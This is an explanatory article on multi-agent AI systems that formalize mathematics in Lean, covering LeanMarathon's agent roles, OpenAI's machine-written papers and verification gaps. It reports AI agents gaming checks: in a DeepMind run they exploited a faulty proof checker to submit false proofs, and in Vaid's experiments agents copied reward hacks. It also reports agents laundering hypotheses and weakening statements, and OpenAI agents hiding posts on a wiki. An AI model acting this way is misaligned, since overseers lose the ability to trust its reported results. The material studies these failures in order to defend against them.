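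The agents' code can't go into Mathlib as it stands. By Claude's own count, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of a statement in another proof file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The repetition arose because each agent proved its theorem in isolation. Mathlib's maintainers, including Buzzard, want each general result to appear once, in a form that people can read. They don't currently accept reviews by AI, and about 3,000 contributions are already open.

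Buzzard expects the larger benefit to come from formalizing current research. Some papers in his field assume results that are "known to the experts", and he wants to see exactly what these papers assume. On a platform like Prove2Me, each such result would have to be a separate statement, which would stay open until somebody proved it.

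## LeanMarathon and the division of work among agents with limited rights

Prove2Me keeps its results consistent by never letting anyone change a statement. But an agent that translates a new research paper into Lean has to invent most of the statements, because the paper skips steps that Lean requires. Some of these statements will be wrong at first. If any agent is allowed to correct them, a correction that helps one proof can break another or change the meaning of the final theorem.

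In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that allows such corrections but limits which agent can make them. In their account, an agent that works alone for many hours loses track of the whole proof, rates its own work too highly, and can't recover once a statement has drifted from the source paper. They assume every agent will make these mistakes, and they try to stop each one from spreading. People supply only the source paper and a separate list of theorems to prove, called the targets.

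### One file for the whole proof

The agents share a single Lean file called the *blueprint*. Each lemma or theorem in it is a *node*. A node holds the Lean statement, the same statement in mathematical prose, a prose proof that cites the earlier nodes it uses, and either a Lean proof or a placeholder. An unproved node looks roughly like this:

```
@[blueprint "lem:tail-bound"
  (statement := /-- the lemma in LaTeX -/)
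  (proof := /-- prose proof citing \cref{lem:peak} and \cref{lem:growth} -/)
  (title := /-- Tail bound -/)
  (latexEnv := "lemma")]
lemma tail_bound ... : ... := by
  sorry_using [peak, growth]
```

The placeholder `sorry_using` is a form of `sorry` that names the results the missing proof should use. A program gets each node's dependencies from Lean and checks that they exactly match the citations in the prose. If an agent finds a Lean proof that doesn't need `growth`, it must also remove the citation of `growth` from the prose. A node can cite only nodes that come before it in the file, so circular proofs are impossible.

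This test checks that the lemmas depend on each other in the same way in the prose and the Lean code, but it can't show that each lemma means the same thing in both. For example, if the prose states a lemma for every n from 1 upwards and the Lean statement starts at 2, the test still passes because the dependencies are the same.

### Four agents with different rights

LeanMarathon's agents communicate only through the blueprint, pull requests and issues. In software development, a *pull request* is a proposed change to a shared file, and an *issue* is a written report of a fault.

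| Agent | What it sees | What it may edit | What it must produce | Failure that its limits contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprinter | paper, targets, blueprint | the whole first draft, with placeholders for proofs | a pull request | a poor division of the proof, where one wrong statement forces many changes |
| Target-Reviewer | targets, blueprint | nothing | an issue, or nothing if the review is clean | a valid proof of the wrong theorem |
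| Worker | targets, blueprint | one node's prose and proof, and helper lemmas just before it | a pull request or an issue | a failed proof, or a proof of a misstated lemma |
| Refiner | paper, targets, blueprint, open issues | the connected group of nodes that a fault affects | a pull request | drift away from the paper, and gaps in the paper itself |

Of the agents that can edit, the Worker has the strictest limits. Its editing tool rejects any change outside the Worker's own node and the strip of file just before it. A Worker also can't change the Lean statement of its node, so it can't make a hard lemma easy by weakening it. Because no two Workers can edit the same lines, the system can accept their changes in any order. Across three runs, it merged 135 Worker pull requests into the blueprint, as many as 16 in one round, without a conflict.

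The Refiner has the widest access, because correcting one statement may mean changing everything that uses it. If a finished proof still compiles after the repair, the Refiner's instructions require it to leave every character unchanged. Otherwise it must replace the whole proof with a placeholder, and a Worker has to prove the node again. In the largest run, the Refiner removed 12 finished proofs this way.

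When one of the three editing agents tries to stop, a script checks whether its pull request has gone through instead of relying on the agent's claim that it is done. If the pull request hasn't gone through, the script returns the error messages and makes the agent continue. A Worker may also stop once it has filed an issue.

### One lemma from draft to proof

In 1980, Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the sum of all the terms 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) is irrational if the whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … grow fast enough. One of the two papers in the evaluation answers this question. Its proof needs estimates of a sum's *tail*, the part that remains after a given number of terms, and the first blueprint contained a false estimate of this kind.

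In the first stage, the Blueprinter writes every statement in Lean, and the Target-Reviewer compares three versions of each target: the one people supplied, the blueprint's prose and the Lean code. If they differ, the Target-Reviewer files an issue, the Refiner makes a repair, and the review starts again. No agent starts proving until a review finds no differences. This review did not catch the false estimate, which was an intermediate lemma, not a target.

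In the second stage, the system picks out every unproved node whose dependencies all have proofs and gives each one to a separate Worker. The Worker starts by treating the statement as suspect. It compares the Lean code with the prose and with the nodes that will use the lemma, and then looks for a counterexample among small or extreme cases. For the tail estimate, a Worker found values that reduced the claim to 1 ≤ 0. A simpler claim with the same fault is

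1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N ≤ 3 log N,

which holds for every N from 2 upwards but fails at N = 1, where the left side is 1 and the logarithm is 0.

The Worker filed an issue, and the Refiner compared the node with the paper. The Refiner has to classify each fault as *drift*, where the blueprint has departed from a sound argument, or as a *source gap*, where the paper's own argument is incomplete. This fault was drift, and the Refiner corrected the estimate's assumptions. In the simpler claim, that would mean adding the condition that N is at least 2. A node repaired like this goes to a Worker in a later round. If that Worker finds no fault, it adjusts the prose to match the Lean statement exactly and then writes the proof.

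Each of these changes had to pass the *merge gate*, an ordinary program that applies seven checks to every pull request. The file must compile, with no warnings except those about placeholders. The prose and Lean dependencies must agree. Every lemma must be used by a later lemma or theorem, since an unused lemma suggests that an agent has departed from the paper's argument. The other four checks concern labels and formatting. None of the seven checks covers meaning, and the false estimate had passed them all because a false statement can compile when a placeholder stands in for its proof.

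The same run also exposed a gap in the published paper. One case of the proof picks an index R where the sequence has a kind of peak, and then the largest index P below R at which aₙ < eⁿ. It then uses aₙ ≥ eⁿ for every n from P + 1 to R + 1. The choice of P guarantees this inequality below R, and the peak guarantees it at R + 1, but a_R may be too small. For example, if the inequality fails only at n = 3 and n = 7, and R is 7, then P is 3 and the proof uses the inequality from 4 to 8, even though it fails at 7. A Worker reported the unjustified step, and the Refiner changed the lemma that selects P so that P may equal R. In the example, P is then 7, the inequality is needed only at n = 8, and the conclusion holds.

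### Three runs on two papers

The second paper concerns *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Zhang and colleagues split the paper into two runs, and the second started from the first's finished blueprint. Numbers marked with a # refer to a public list of Erdős's problems. The Erdős–Graham paper answers #1051.

| | Erdős–Graham | #1196 | #164 and #1217 |
|---|---|---|---|
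| Target theorems | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Rounds | 19 | 17 | 40 |
| Workers launched | 58 | 33 | 111 |
| Lemmas and theorems proved | 111 | 44 | 103 |
| Longest chain of agent work | 11 h 38 min | 11 h 33 min | 40 h 43 min |
| Cost of model use | $257 | $189 | $624 |

The system proved all seven targets with no `sorry` and no added axioms. The 258 lemmas and theorems cost $1,070 in model use, or about $4 each, excluding the researchers' time and an earlier failed attempt. The reported times exclude waiting for the merge gate, and the Erdős–Graham run took about three days from start to finish.

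Much of the work went into steps that the papers do not spell out. The proof of #1217 takes about 62 lines in the paper and about 84 nodes in the blueprint, where the phrase "an induction gives" became 22 nodes. The Refiner repaired one lemma for #1217 in ten different rounds. In that run it classified 26 faults as drift and six as source gaps, so the agents' own mistranslations caused most of the repairs.

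Zhang and colleagues gave the same inputs to Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent. It ran for 40 hours on the Erdős–Graham paper and left gaps at the two deepest steps. On #1196 it ran for 24 hours and produced a 24-line file whose only theorem had no proof. The papers were therefore hard for at least one other system, but this doesn't show that the four roles made the difference, because the two systems also differ in their models and in many other ways. Other people had already formalized #1196 and #164 with different agents, so these theorems don't require LeanMarathon's division of work.

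Three successful runs are enough to show that the design can finish a research paper, but too few to estimate how often it would. A system that finishes half of all such papers would finish both of two papers one time in four. The two papers tested are also from the same branch of number theory, and the final version of the system ran only once on each target.

Zhang and colleagues also report a failure on a third paper, OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The argument relies on algebraic number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The agents defined a number field, a central object in that theory, as a dummy record and completed the key step with placeholder values. The result compiled and passed the merge gate, though it established nothing. The run then stalled without proving the target, because the later geometry needed properties that the dummy objects lacked. The dummy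 definition was harmless here because the target theorem is about distances in the plane and doesn't mention number fields. If the target's statement had used that definition, the agents might have proved it easily, and only the Target-Reviewer could have stopped them.

### What an earlier version got wrong

The first attempt at the Erdős–Graham paper used an earlier version of the system. It ran for about twelve days, restarted its blueprint about eight times and filed 137 issues. It ended with 26 placeholders and none of the targets proved.

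Zhang and colleagues blame two rules in the earlier version. One barred the Refiner from seeing the paper, so when a Worker reported a fault, the Refiner could not tell drift from a source gap, and it invented constructions that the paper does not contain. The other let a Worker declare a lemma impossible to formalize if its estimated proof exceeded a fixed number of lines, and Workers used this to hand back lemmas that were merely long. In the current version, a Worker may file an issue only for a definite fault, such as a counterexample or a wrong statement. Workers filed 16 issues in the new run, each time citing such a fault.

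The first explanation has better evidence. People who examined the stalled blueprint found that it had replaced part of the paper's argument with a new condition, while only 14 of the 137 issues cited the line limit. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison controlled, but they changed both rules together and ran each version once. After watching early runs on this paper, they also put a fixed limit on automatic proof search, which may be a third difference. The episode is still a useful warning about limited rights, because a narrow view of the source probably caused the mistakes that narrow editing rights kept from spreading.

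### Assumptions that hide an unproved step

An agent that can't prove a step may be able to add it as an assumption. Suppose it has to prove p → r from the single assumption `hA : p → q`. It can't prove q → r, so it adds `hB : q → r` to the assumptions. Lean rightly accepts the resulting theorem, `chain`, but the agent has assumed the part it was supposed to prove.

Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this *hypothesis laundering* in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*. They had agents formalize theorems from a standard textbook on how statistical estimates behave as the amount of data grows. One theorem sets a lower limit on the worst-case error of any estimator. It applies to every "bowl-shaped" loss function (a loss function assigns a penalty to each error). When the agents got stuck, they added the assumption that the penalty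 grows without limit as the error grows.

That assumption weakens the theorem by excluding, for example, a rule that assigns a loss of 1 to any error beyond a tolerance and 0 otherwise, which is bowl-shaped but never exceeds 1. The agents added three more unsupported assumptions to the same theorem. Throughout, the code compiled, contained no `sorry` and used only the standard axioms.

A related fault, *definition drift*, hides the extra assumption inside a definition. For another theorem, the agents' proof needed a stronger kind of differentiability than the textbook's, and they first added this requirement to the theorem's assumptions. In a later attempt, they moved it into the Lean definition of differentiability, so the theorem's list of assumptions no longer showed it. A beam module would do the same if it deleted "the wall is rigid" from its contract and made rigid walls part of the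 definition of a beam.

To counter both faults, Wei and colleagues use an agent called the Auditor. It keeps a table with a row for every assumption of a main theorem and every part of a definition that the theorem uses. Each row has to fall into one of four classes:

- The textbook contains the assumption word for word, and the row gives the quotation and page.
- The textbook's wording implies it. A phrase such as "has covariance matrix", for instance, makes sense only if the variances are finite.
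- Lean needs it for a technical reason, which the row must spell out. "Implicit in book" is not enough.
- Nothing in the textbook supports it. The agents then have to remove it and find another proof, unless a person approves it.

A program compares each theorem and its definitions with a saved copy and flags every change. The Auditor then judges whether each change is faithful. In both cases the Auditor found no support in the textbook, and the agents abandoned their proofs. They then proved the error bound by following the textbook's argument more closely, and rebuilt the other proof around a construction from one of the textbook's examples. The finished library has about 80,700 lines. By the Auditor's own classification, its five main theorems contain no unsupported assumption.

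Fixed statements like Prove2Me's would also have blocked both changes. They don't help if the extra assumption is there from the start, but the Auditor's table can expose that too.

The textbook states the error bound for any sequence of estimators, but its proof begins by adding two conditions. Wei and colleagues include both in the Lean theorem and put them in the best-supported class because they are quoted word for word from the book. Even with this support, the Lean theorem is weaker than the textbook's stated result, because it covers only what the textbook proves.

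LeanMarathon's work on #1196 produced a borderline case. The theorem bounds a sum over a primitive set that may be infinite. Lean gives any divergent infinite sum the value 0, even 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so an upper bound can hold for such a sum without meaning anything. The repair was to assume that the sum converges. This assumption does not weaken the theorem, although it appears to, because every finite subset of a primitive set is also primitive. The theorem therefore puts the same bound on all the finite sums, and convergence follows. A reviewer could not have seen this by comparing the wording and would have had to find the argument.

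Some projects deliberately leave an explicit assumption in a theorem. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a formalization of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a unit segment in every direction. The main theorem takes one difficult estimate as a named assumption. A separate team proved that estimate, and the released code combines the two results into a theorem without the assumption.

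### Leaving coordination to a program

In the statistics system, an agent called the Manager decides which of seven specialists works next. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 2* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an ordinary program, rather than a model, makes every decision about which agent runs and what it receives. Its six agents split a theorem into lemmas, look for counterexamples, prove the lemmas and assemble the results. The program also passes error messages between agents unchanged, whereas an agent that summarized them might leave out a line that the next agent needed.

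The pipeline was an entry in a competition at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, on proving theorems from theoretical computer science in Lean. *A Complete Lean Formalization of a TCS Proving Benchmark* (2026) lists binary heaps and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm among the topics of the first phase. The pipeline solved 30 of the 34 challenges without human help, according to its developers' own Lean checks. Those 30 were worth only 600 of the 1,000 points, an average of 20 each, while the four it missed were worth an average of 100.

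The competition's organizers supplied the definitions and formal statements, which also removed the problem that takes up most of LeanMarathon's first stage. *LeanFlow* (2026), which describes the second-ranked entry, reports that the official test used a comparator. When the statements are fixed, a program can judge every result. A system that starts from a paper has no official Lean version of the statements.

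How much structure the agents need also depends on the models. Numina Fuse, the system behind much of the Kakeya project, began 2026 as a single agent and then became a fixed sequence of writers, reviewers and provers. By September, a leading agent was choosing what to delegate and when. As models became capable of longer tasks, the developers first removed the rules that existed only to keep tasks short. In the last two weeks of the Kakeya work, one researcher stopped using Fuse and finished the proof by directing Claude models. Asher and colleagues report these design changes from experience and did not measure their effects. They kept some roles separate, though. The leading agent still can't write proofs, and they gave the reviewing agents more to do after finding errors in the Kakeya statements.

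### Who judges whether a statement is faithful

All four LeanMarathon agents run on GPT-5.5, so the Target-Reviewer may make the same mistakes as the Blueprinter, even though it has its own instructions and no record of the Blueprinter's reasoning.

The run on #1217 shows how such an error can survive. The target concerns sets of positive density, and the blueprint defined density through a limit of real numbers. Lean assigns 0 to that limit when the quantity grows without bound, so the definition could give density 0 to a set that is far from sparse. The Target-Reviewer had already approved the targets, and the Refiner corrected the definition only in round 26 of 40. Zhang and colleagues describe no further target review in the second stage, although the Refiner can still change a target there. A person could manage to read seven theorems and their definitions, but the design doesn't require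 it. In Prove2Me's read-back, a person at least makes the final comparison.

Better instructions can make a model's review more useful. In *FORMATHEORIA*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalized nearly a million lines of group theory from books and papers. Before a proving agent starts, a program records a fingerprint of every existing statement, and it rejects the agent's work if any fingerprint has changed. A separate agent reviews each new statement against the source. It starts fresh every time and follows a checklist, which first asks it to check whether part of a theorem's conclusion has been moved into its assumptions. In one part of the project, reviewers sent back 11 of 14 sections on the first attempt, although Lean had accepted them all.

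In a pilot test on ten items, the translating agent got six right without review and nine with it. After another agent used earlier mistakes to improve the checklist, all ten were right. The gain from review is encouraging, but the better checklist added only one correct item. On a larger set of 197 cases from real Lean projects, the best model tested in *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) agreed with the reference judgments 83% of the time.

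In the Kakeya project, people had to find the most serious errors. One agent could not prove a lemma, so it replaced the statement with a stronger one that nobody could prove. A mathematician noticed the change, and people later found three more faulty statements, including one whose assumptions could never hold. Fuse therefore records three things for each statement: the status assigned by an agent or person, whether Lean has confirmed a complete proof, and whether a reviewer has compared the statement with its source.

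## A hundred agents with a faulty proof checker

Prove2Me and LeanMarathon can both prove a badly translated statement, but the proof does at least match the statement on file. In 2026 a group at Google DeepMind ran 100 agents with a checker that did not guarantee this match. One agent found the weakness after about an hour. Half an hour later the checker had marked every problem as solved, though nearly half had no genuine proof.

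Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe the run in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). They wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, and had not planned to study cheating.

### The checker and the library

All the agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, which described them as peers at a scientific conference. Each had its own mathematical persona and isolated workspace. Their job was to prove 71 statements written in Lean. The statements ranged from simple problems to unsolved conjectures, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research.

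The agents could post on a public board, send each other direct messages and read a shared library. Whenever the checker accepted a submission, the platform added the file to the library, closed the problem permanently and credited the agent that had submitted first. The instructions said that proofs had to be "mathematically genuine" and that any attempt to bypass the checker would earn zero credit, but only the checker enforced these rules.

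According to the technology site tbreak, the checker ran only three tests: the file had to compile in Lean, the parts that agents were not supposed to edit had to match a template character by character, and certain words could not appear. These tests did not establish that the proof Lean accepted was a proof of the original statement, which is what Prove2Me's exact type matching and a comparator are meant to check.

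The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta was then working around a bug that had made the checker misread one of its answers when it noticed that the checker would also accept false proofs. It saved the discovery in its notes for future runs. Over the next 27 minutes, the checker marked the other 34 problems as solved.

That is one problem every 48 seconds, compared with one every 92 seconds in the first hour, even though the agents had presumably solved the easier problems first. A simple alarm on the rate of acceptance might have caught the fraud in progress.

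### How one false acceptance became a pattern

Agents read the library to learn proof techniques from each other's successes. After 12:15, the library also contained fraudulent proofs. Agents worked out how these had passed the checker and wrote the method into their own reference notes. The method could spread without anyone recommending it, because the platform automatically published each false proof alongside the real ones, with the same status.

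The library also changed what agents believed about the rules. One agent took the threat of zero credit seriously until it saw other agents' false proofs accepted, then wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Others started cheating because each false proof closed a problem that an honest agent might still have been working on. One of them tried to compete "with math alone" but switched to false proofs after cheating agents repeatedly finished first.

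Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups. Nine used the flaw without hesitation, five refused at first but later used it, 24 objected, and 62 never noticed it. The overall cheating rate of 14% understates how tempting the flaw was, since most agents never had to choose whether to use it. Of the 38 that noticed it, 14 (37%) cheated.

### Why the objectors could not undo it

Some of the agents investigated thoroughly, though nobody had asked them to police each other. Prover-beta audited the library and told three other agents that the proofs they were struggling to understand contained no mathematics. Prover-rho reproduced the flaw in a private test file, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left the run. Prover-phi demanded that the organizers remove the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems.

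The agents sent formal complaints to a feedback channel that they thought reached the organizers. Nobody was monitoring it, and the researchers read the complaints only afterwards. The agents could not dispute a result, remove a file from the library or penalize whoever had submitted it. They could persuade one another by posting warnings on the board, but the false proof stayed in the library and the problem stayed closed. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

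The same division into cheats, converts and objectors appeared in other, independent runs, so it was not a fluke. The 27 minutes and the group sizes are less certain because they come from one run, and a hundred copies of one model reading one library are not a hundred independent observations. If the problems had lasted another hour, many of the 62 would have found out and had to take a side, and we can't tell which. Prover-phi also suspected that the researchers had planted the open problems as a test, and agents that suspect a test may behave differently.

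A single run also cannot show which cause mattered most, because the library, the closing of solved problems and the unread complaints were all present.

### Vaid's experiments on copying

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied some of these conditions one at a time. The study comprises 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong. Suppose a function should double its input, but the faulty test expects 3 to give 7. Correct code returns 6, so it fails the test. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning 7 whenever the input was 3.

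When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" according to the tests. In the first round this record was empty, yet 33% cheated. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. This description of the checker was enough to produce the first cheats. When single agents were given the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

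Most agents followed a teammate's cheat once it appeared in the record as accepted. The figures below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
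| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and one warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

The last two rows help explain why DeepMind's objectors made so little difference. A warning in the team chat worked if it arrived before the system had accepted the cheat, but mostly failed afterwards. In DeepMind's run, every warning came too late because the agents learned of the flaw from proofs that the checker had already accepted.

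The AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats in the record cheated anyway. Vaid offers two explanations for copying: agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they may learn a method from the record that they had not thought of. The second explanation fits the reviewer result better, because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. If that explanation is right, a system that catches a false result should also stop showing it to other agents, though Vaid did not test this.

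Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

These rates probably don't carry over to proofs. DeepMind's agents had a better alternative to cheating, because their checker had accepted 37 honest proofs, while honest code could never pass Vaid's faulty tests. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, though Vaid notes another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models, and because Vaid assigned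 agents to conditions rather than relying on what they happened to see.

### Juries that can retract a result

DeepMind's next paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (4 December 2026), let juries of agents retract a proof and expel the agent responsible, powers that the objectors had lacked. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions. These again used 100 agents and 71 Lean conjectures, but mostly with newer Gemini 4 models.

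Without these powers, fraudulent proofs made up 44% to 50% of the total. The first run's 48% (34 of 71) falls in that range. With the powers, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agent. As before, nobody had told them to watch each other. This is much better evidence than the first run because the researchers compared conditions with and without the powers, although 200 runs over 37 conditions is only five or six per condition.

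The juries failed when about half the agents belonged to a dishonest bloc, which took over the juries and used them to expel honest agents. To see why half is the danger point, suppose a jury has five members, drawn at random from 100 agents, and decides by majority. If 14 of the agents are dishonest, as in the first run, they hold a majority on about one jury in fifty, and a larger jury makes that even rarer. If 50 are dishonest, they hold a majority on half of all juries, and a larger jury doesn't help. Each honest agent they expel then improves their chances of controlling the next jury.

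Independent juries and juries of designated "police" agents resisted takeover better. But giving the power to a fixed group creates the risk that the group itself is dishonest. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulated a society of AI agents in which a central host judged complaints between organizations. The host protected everyone as long as it was honest. When its own organization cheated, the host upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents and all 55 of its false reports against innocent ones. The study used a single model and told one agent to offend, so it shows what a dishonest judge can do but not how often a judge would turn dishonest.

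Any juror can compile a Lean proof against the original statement and see whether it passes, an advantage that judges in most disputes lack. Other claims may be too vague to settle. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) follows one prediction on AITRAP, a platform where agents register claims and challenge each other's in a public record. At first, no one could carry out the prediction's test because several of its terms were undefined. Other agents filed three challenges, and the test went through four versions in three days before anyone could apply it and reject the prediction.

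### Whether a better checker would have been enough

Several of DeepMind's agents, including some that had cheated, proposed checking that each proof matches its original statement. For this particular flaw, that check would probably have been enough. If it had been there from the start, the false proofs would not have entered the library, and agents would have had no reason to think the warning was a bluff. Vaid's results also support prevention, since neither a warning nor a reversal did much once the system had accepted a cheat. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

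Paglieri and colleagues reject this reading. They argue that repairing checkers is a game of cat and mouse in which the agents looking for flaws are faster and more persistent. This is a good argument against a list of forbidden words, which works only if its author has thought of every trick, but a weaker one against a comparator, which directly tests the property that matters, whatever trick an agent tries.

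The case for retraction is stronger where no comparator can help. A valid proof of a mistranslated conjecture will pass every check. A report that an agent has measured a load or finished a task may have no formal statement to compare. Comparators can also miss flaws in Lean's kernel. In each case, someone may discover the mistake after other modules have begun to rely on the claim, and the system then needs a way to withdraw it.

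Closing the library would be a poor substitute. The Next Web account stresses that agents uncovered the fraud by reading the same files that had spread it. Agents may also find other ways to communicate. Clark describes a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents, which were only supposed to read web pages, left about 18,000 posts for each other on an obscure German wiki. It might be better to move a retracted proof out of the library that agents search for ideas but keep it where auditors can examine it.

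Withdrawing the proof is easier than undoing its effects. In a system like Prove2Me, every result that depends on the retracted one must also be reopened, and the dependency graph identifies them. But no graph tracks what the agents have learned, and several of DeepMind's agents had already copied the method into their own notes. Those notes remain when a jury retracts a file from the library.

Replacing the agents may help. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those who had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Notes written to preserve the method for later runs, like prover-theta's, might lead to more cheating.

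## OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers and what a passed check establishes

DeepMind's agents copied false proofs because their checker had labelled the proofs as accepted. People who use machine-written mathematics see a similar label when a paper comes with a note that Lean has checked its proof. In October 2026, they suddenly had hundreds of such papers to judge.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, announced a collection of new results from an internal model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Some of the 722 papers include Lean code, and some have only a written proof.

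Buzzard discussed the collection in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post on his Xena Project blog. He listed four questions to ask before believing a theorem because Lean checked it: whether the Lean statement matches the paper's, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had answered all four, although he had no reason to think any would fail.

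He says around 45% of the papers have Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but later refers to 290 theorems with Lean code, which is 40% of 722. Several papers may share a theorem, but he doesn't explain the difference. In around 38 cases, about one in eight on either count, there is a serious gap because the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

Three of the papers have been retracted so far, all because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors. If 55% of the papers have no code, three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six. If the three retracted papers share one mistake, they count as a single observation.

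### Whether the Lean statement matches the paper's

Buzzard's first example is a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. With different letters, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

This compiles, because it is a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Excluding the case where all three numbers are 0 isn't enough, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The statement needs the conditions x > 0 and y > 0.

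A mistake like this does little harm, because nobody can prove the false statement. Typing x < 0 instead of x > 0 would be worse, because the theorem would then have a trivial proof, as the beam contract did when its assumption could never hold.

When the code and the paper differ in OpenAI's collection, the code usually proves less than the paper does. Paper 194 concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in itself, but the proof of the full conjecture exists only in prose. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the collection before some of the formalizations were finished.

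A Lean expert can spot the missing zero condition at a glance, but some statements take far more reading. A *finite simple group* is a finite system of symmetries that can't be broken down into smaller ones, just as a prime number can't be factored. The classification theorem lists all of them, in several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the *sporadic groups*. By November 2026 the company Axiom had a Lean proof. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-written Lean library. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

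He thinks the strongest evidence for the definitions, by far, is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. The list of primes below 20 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19) illustrates both the strength and the limit of this evidence. If somebody types 18 in place of 17, the claim "every prime below 20 is on the list" becomes false and can't be proved. If somebody adds 18 and keeps 17, the claim is still true. Similarly, a proof that every finite simple group is on Axiom's list is good evidence that none is missing, but it can't show that everything on the list is a finite simple group.

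An open problem doesn't have even this evidence. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and there is no proof to test them.

Most of OpenAI's earlier results needed much less reading. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean code for ten results that the company released in August and found that the parts stating the theorems make up 0.263% of the code. For one theorem, about a conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes, they fill 223 lines. Anybody who knows Lean can read that much quickly, but judging whether it matches what Connes conjectured takes several days and a specialist in the field who also reads Lean fluently.

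Even when the statements match, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between finding some Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem and translating a text so that every definition and step keeps its meaning. They examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up, and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. *ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a way to audit Lean proofs, describes the mismatch as a change in the OpenAI paper's assumptions about derivatives. A module that uses only the theorem can still rely on it, provided that the Lean statement is right, but a mathematician who borrows a step from the written proof can't cite the Lean proof as support for that step.

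Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no program can decide in every case whether a translation preserves meaning. People and programs can still settle many individual cases, as Buzzard did with the Fermat statement.

### Whether the code compiles

Compiling somebody else's Lean code can be risky because Lean runs programs during compilation, and a hostile or careless one could delete files. Buzzard therefore put the Fermat code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. He refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and he had to borrow a machine to do that.

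The answer also depends on the version of Lean. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied Buzzard's questions to 26 of the site's own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. Lean now listed an extra standard axiom for eight theorems in the other files, although nobody had changed them. One of these theorems, about even numbers, meant the same as before, but it relies on a basic fact about how Lean tests whether two numbers are equal, and the new release uses the axiom to prove that fact.

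The audit found a more serious problem on the first question, as thirteen statements on the website went beyond what the files prove. This is one small site's audit of itself, but it is notable that all the kernels agreed even though so many descriptions were wrong.

### What a comparator does

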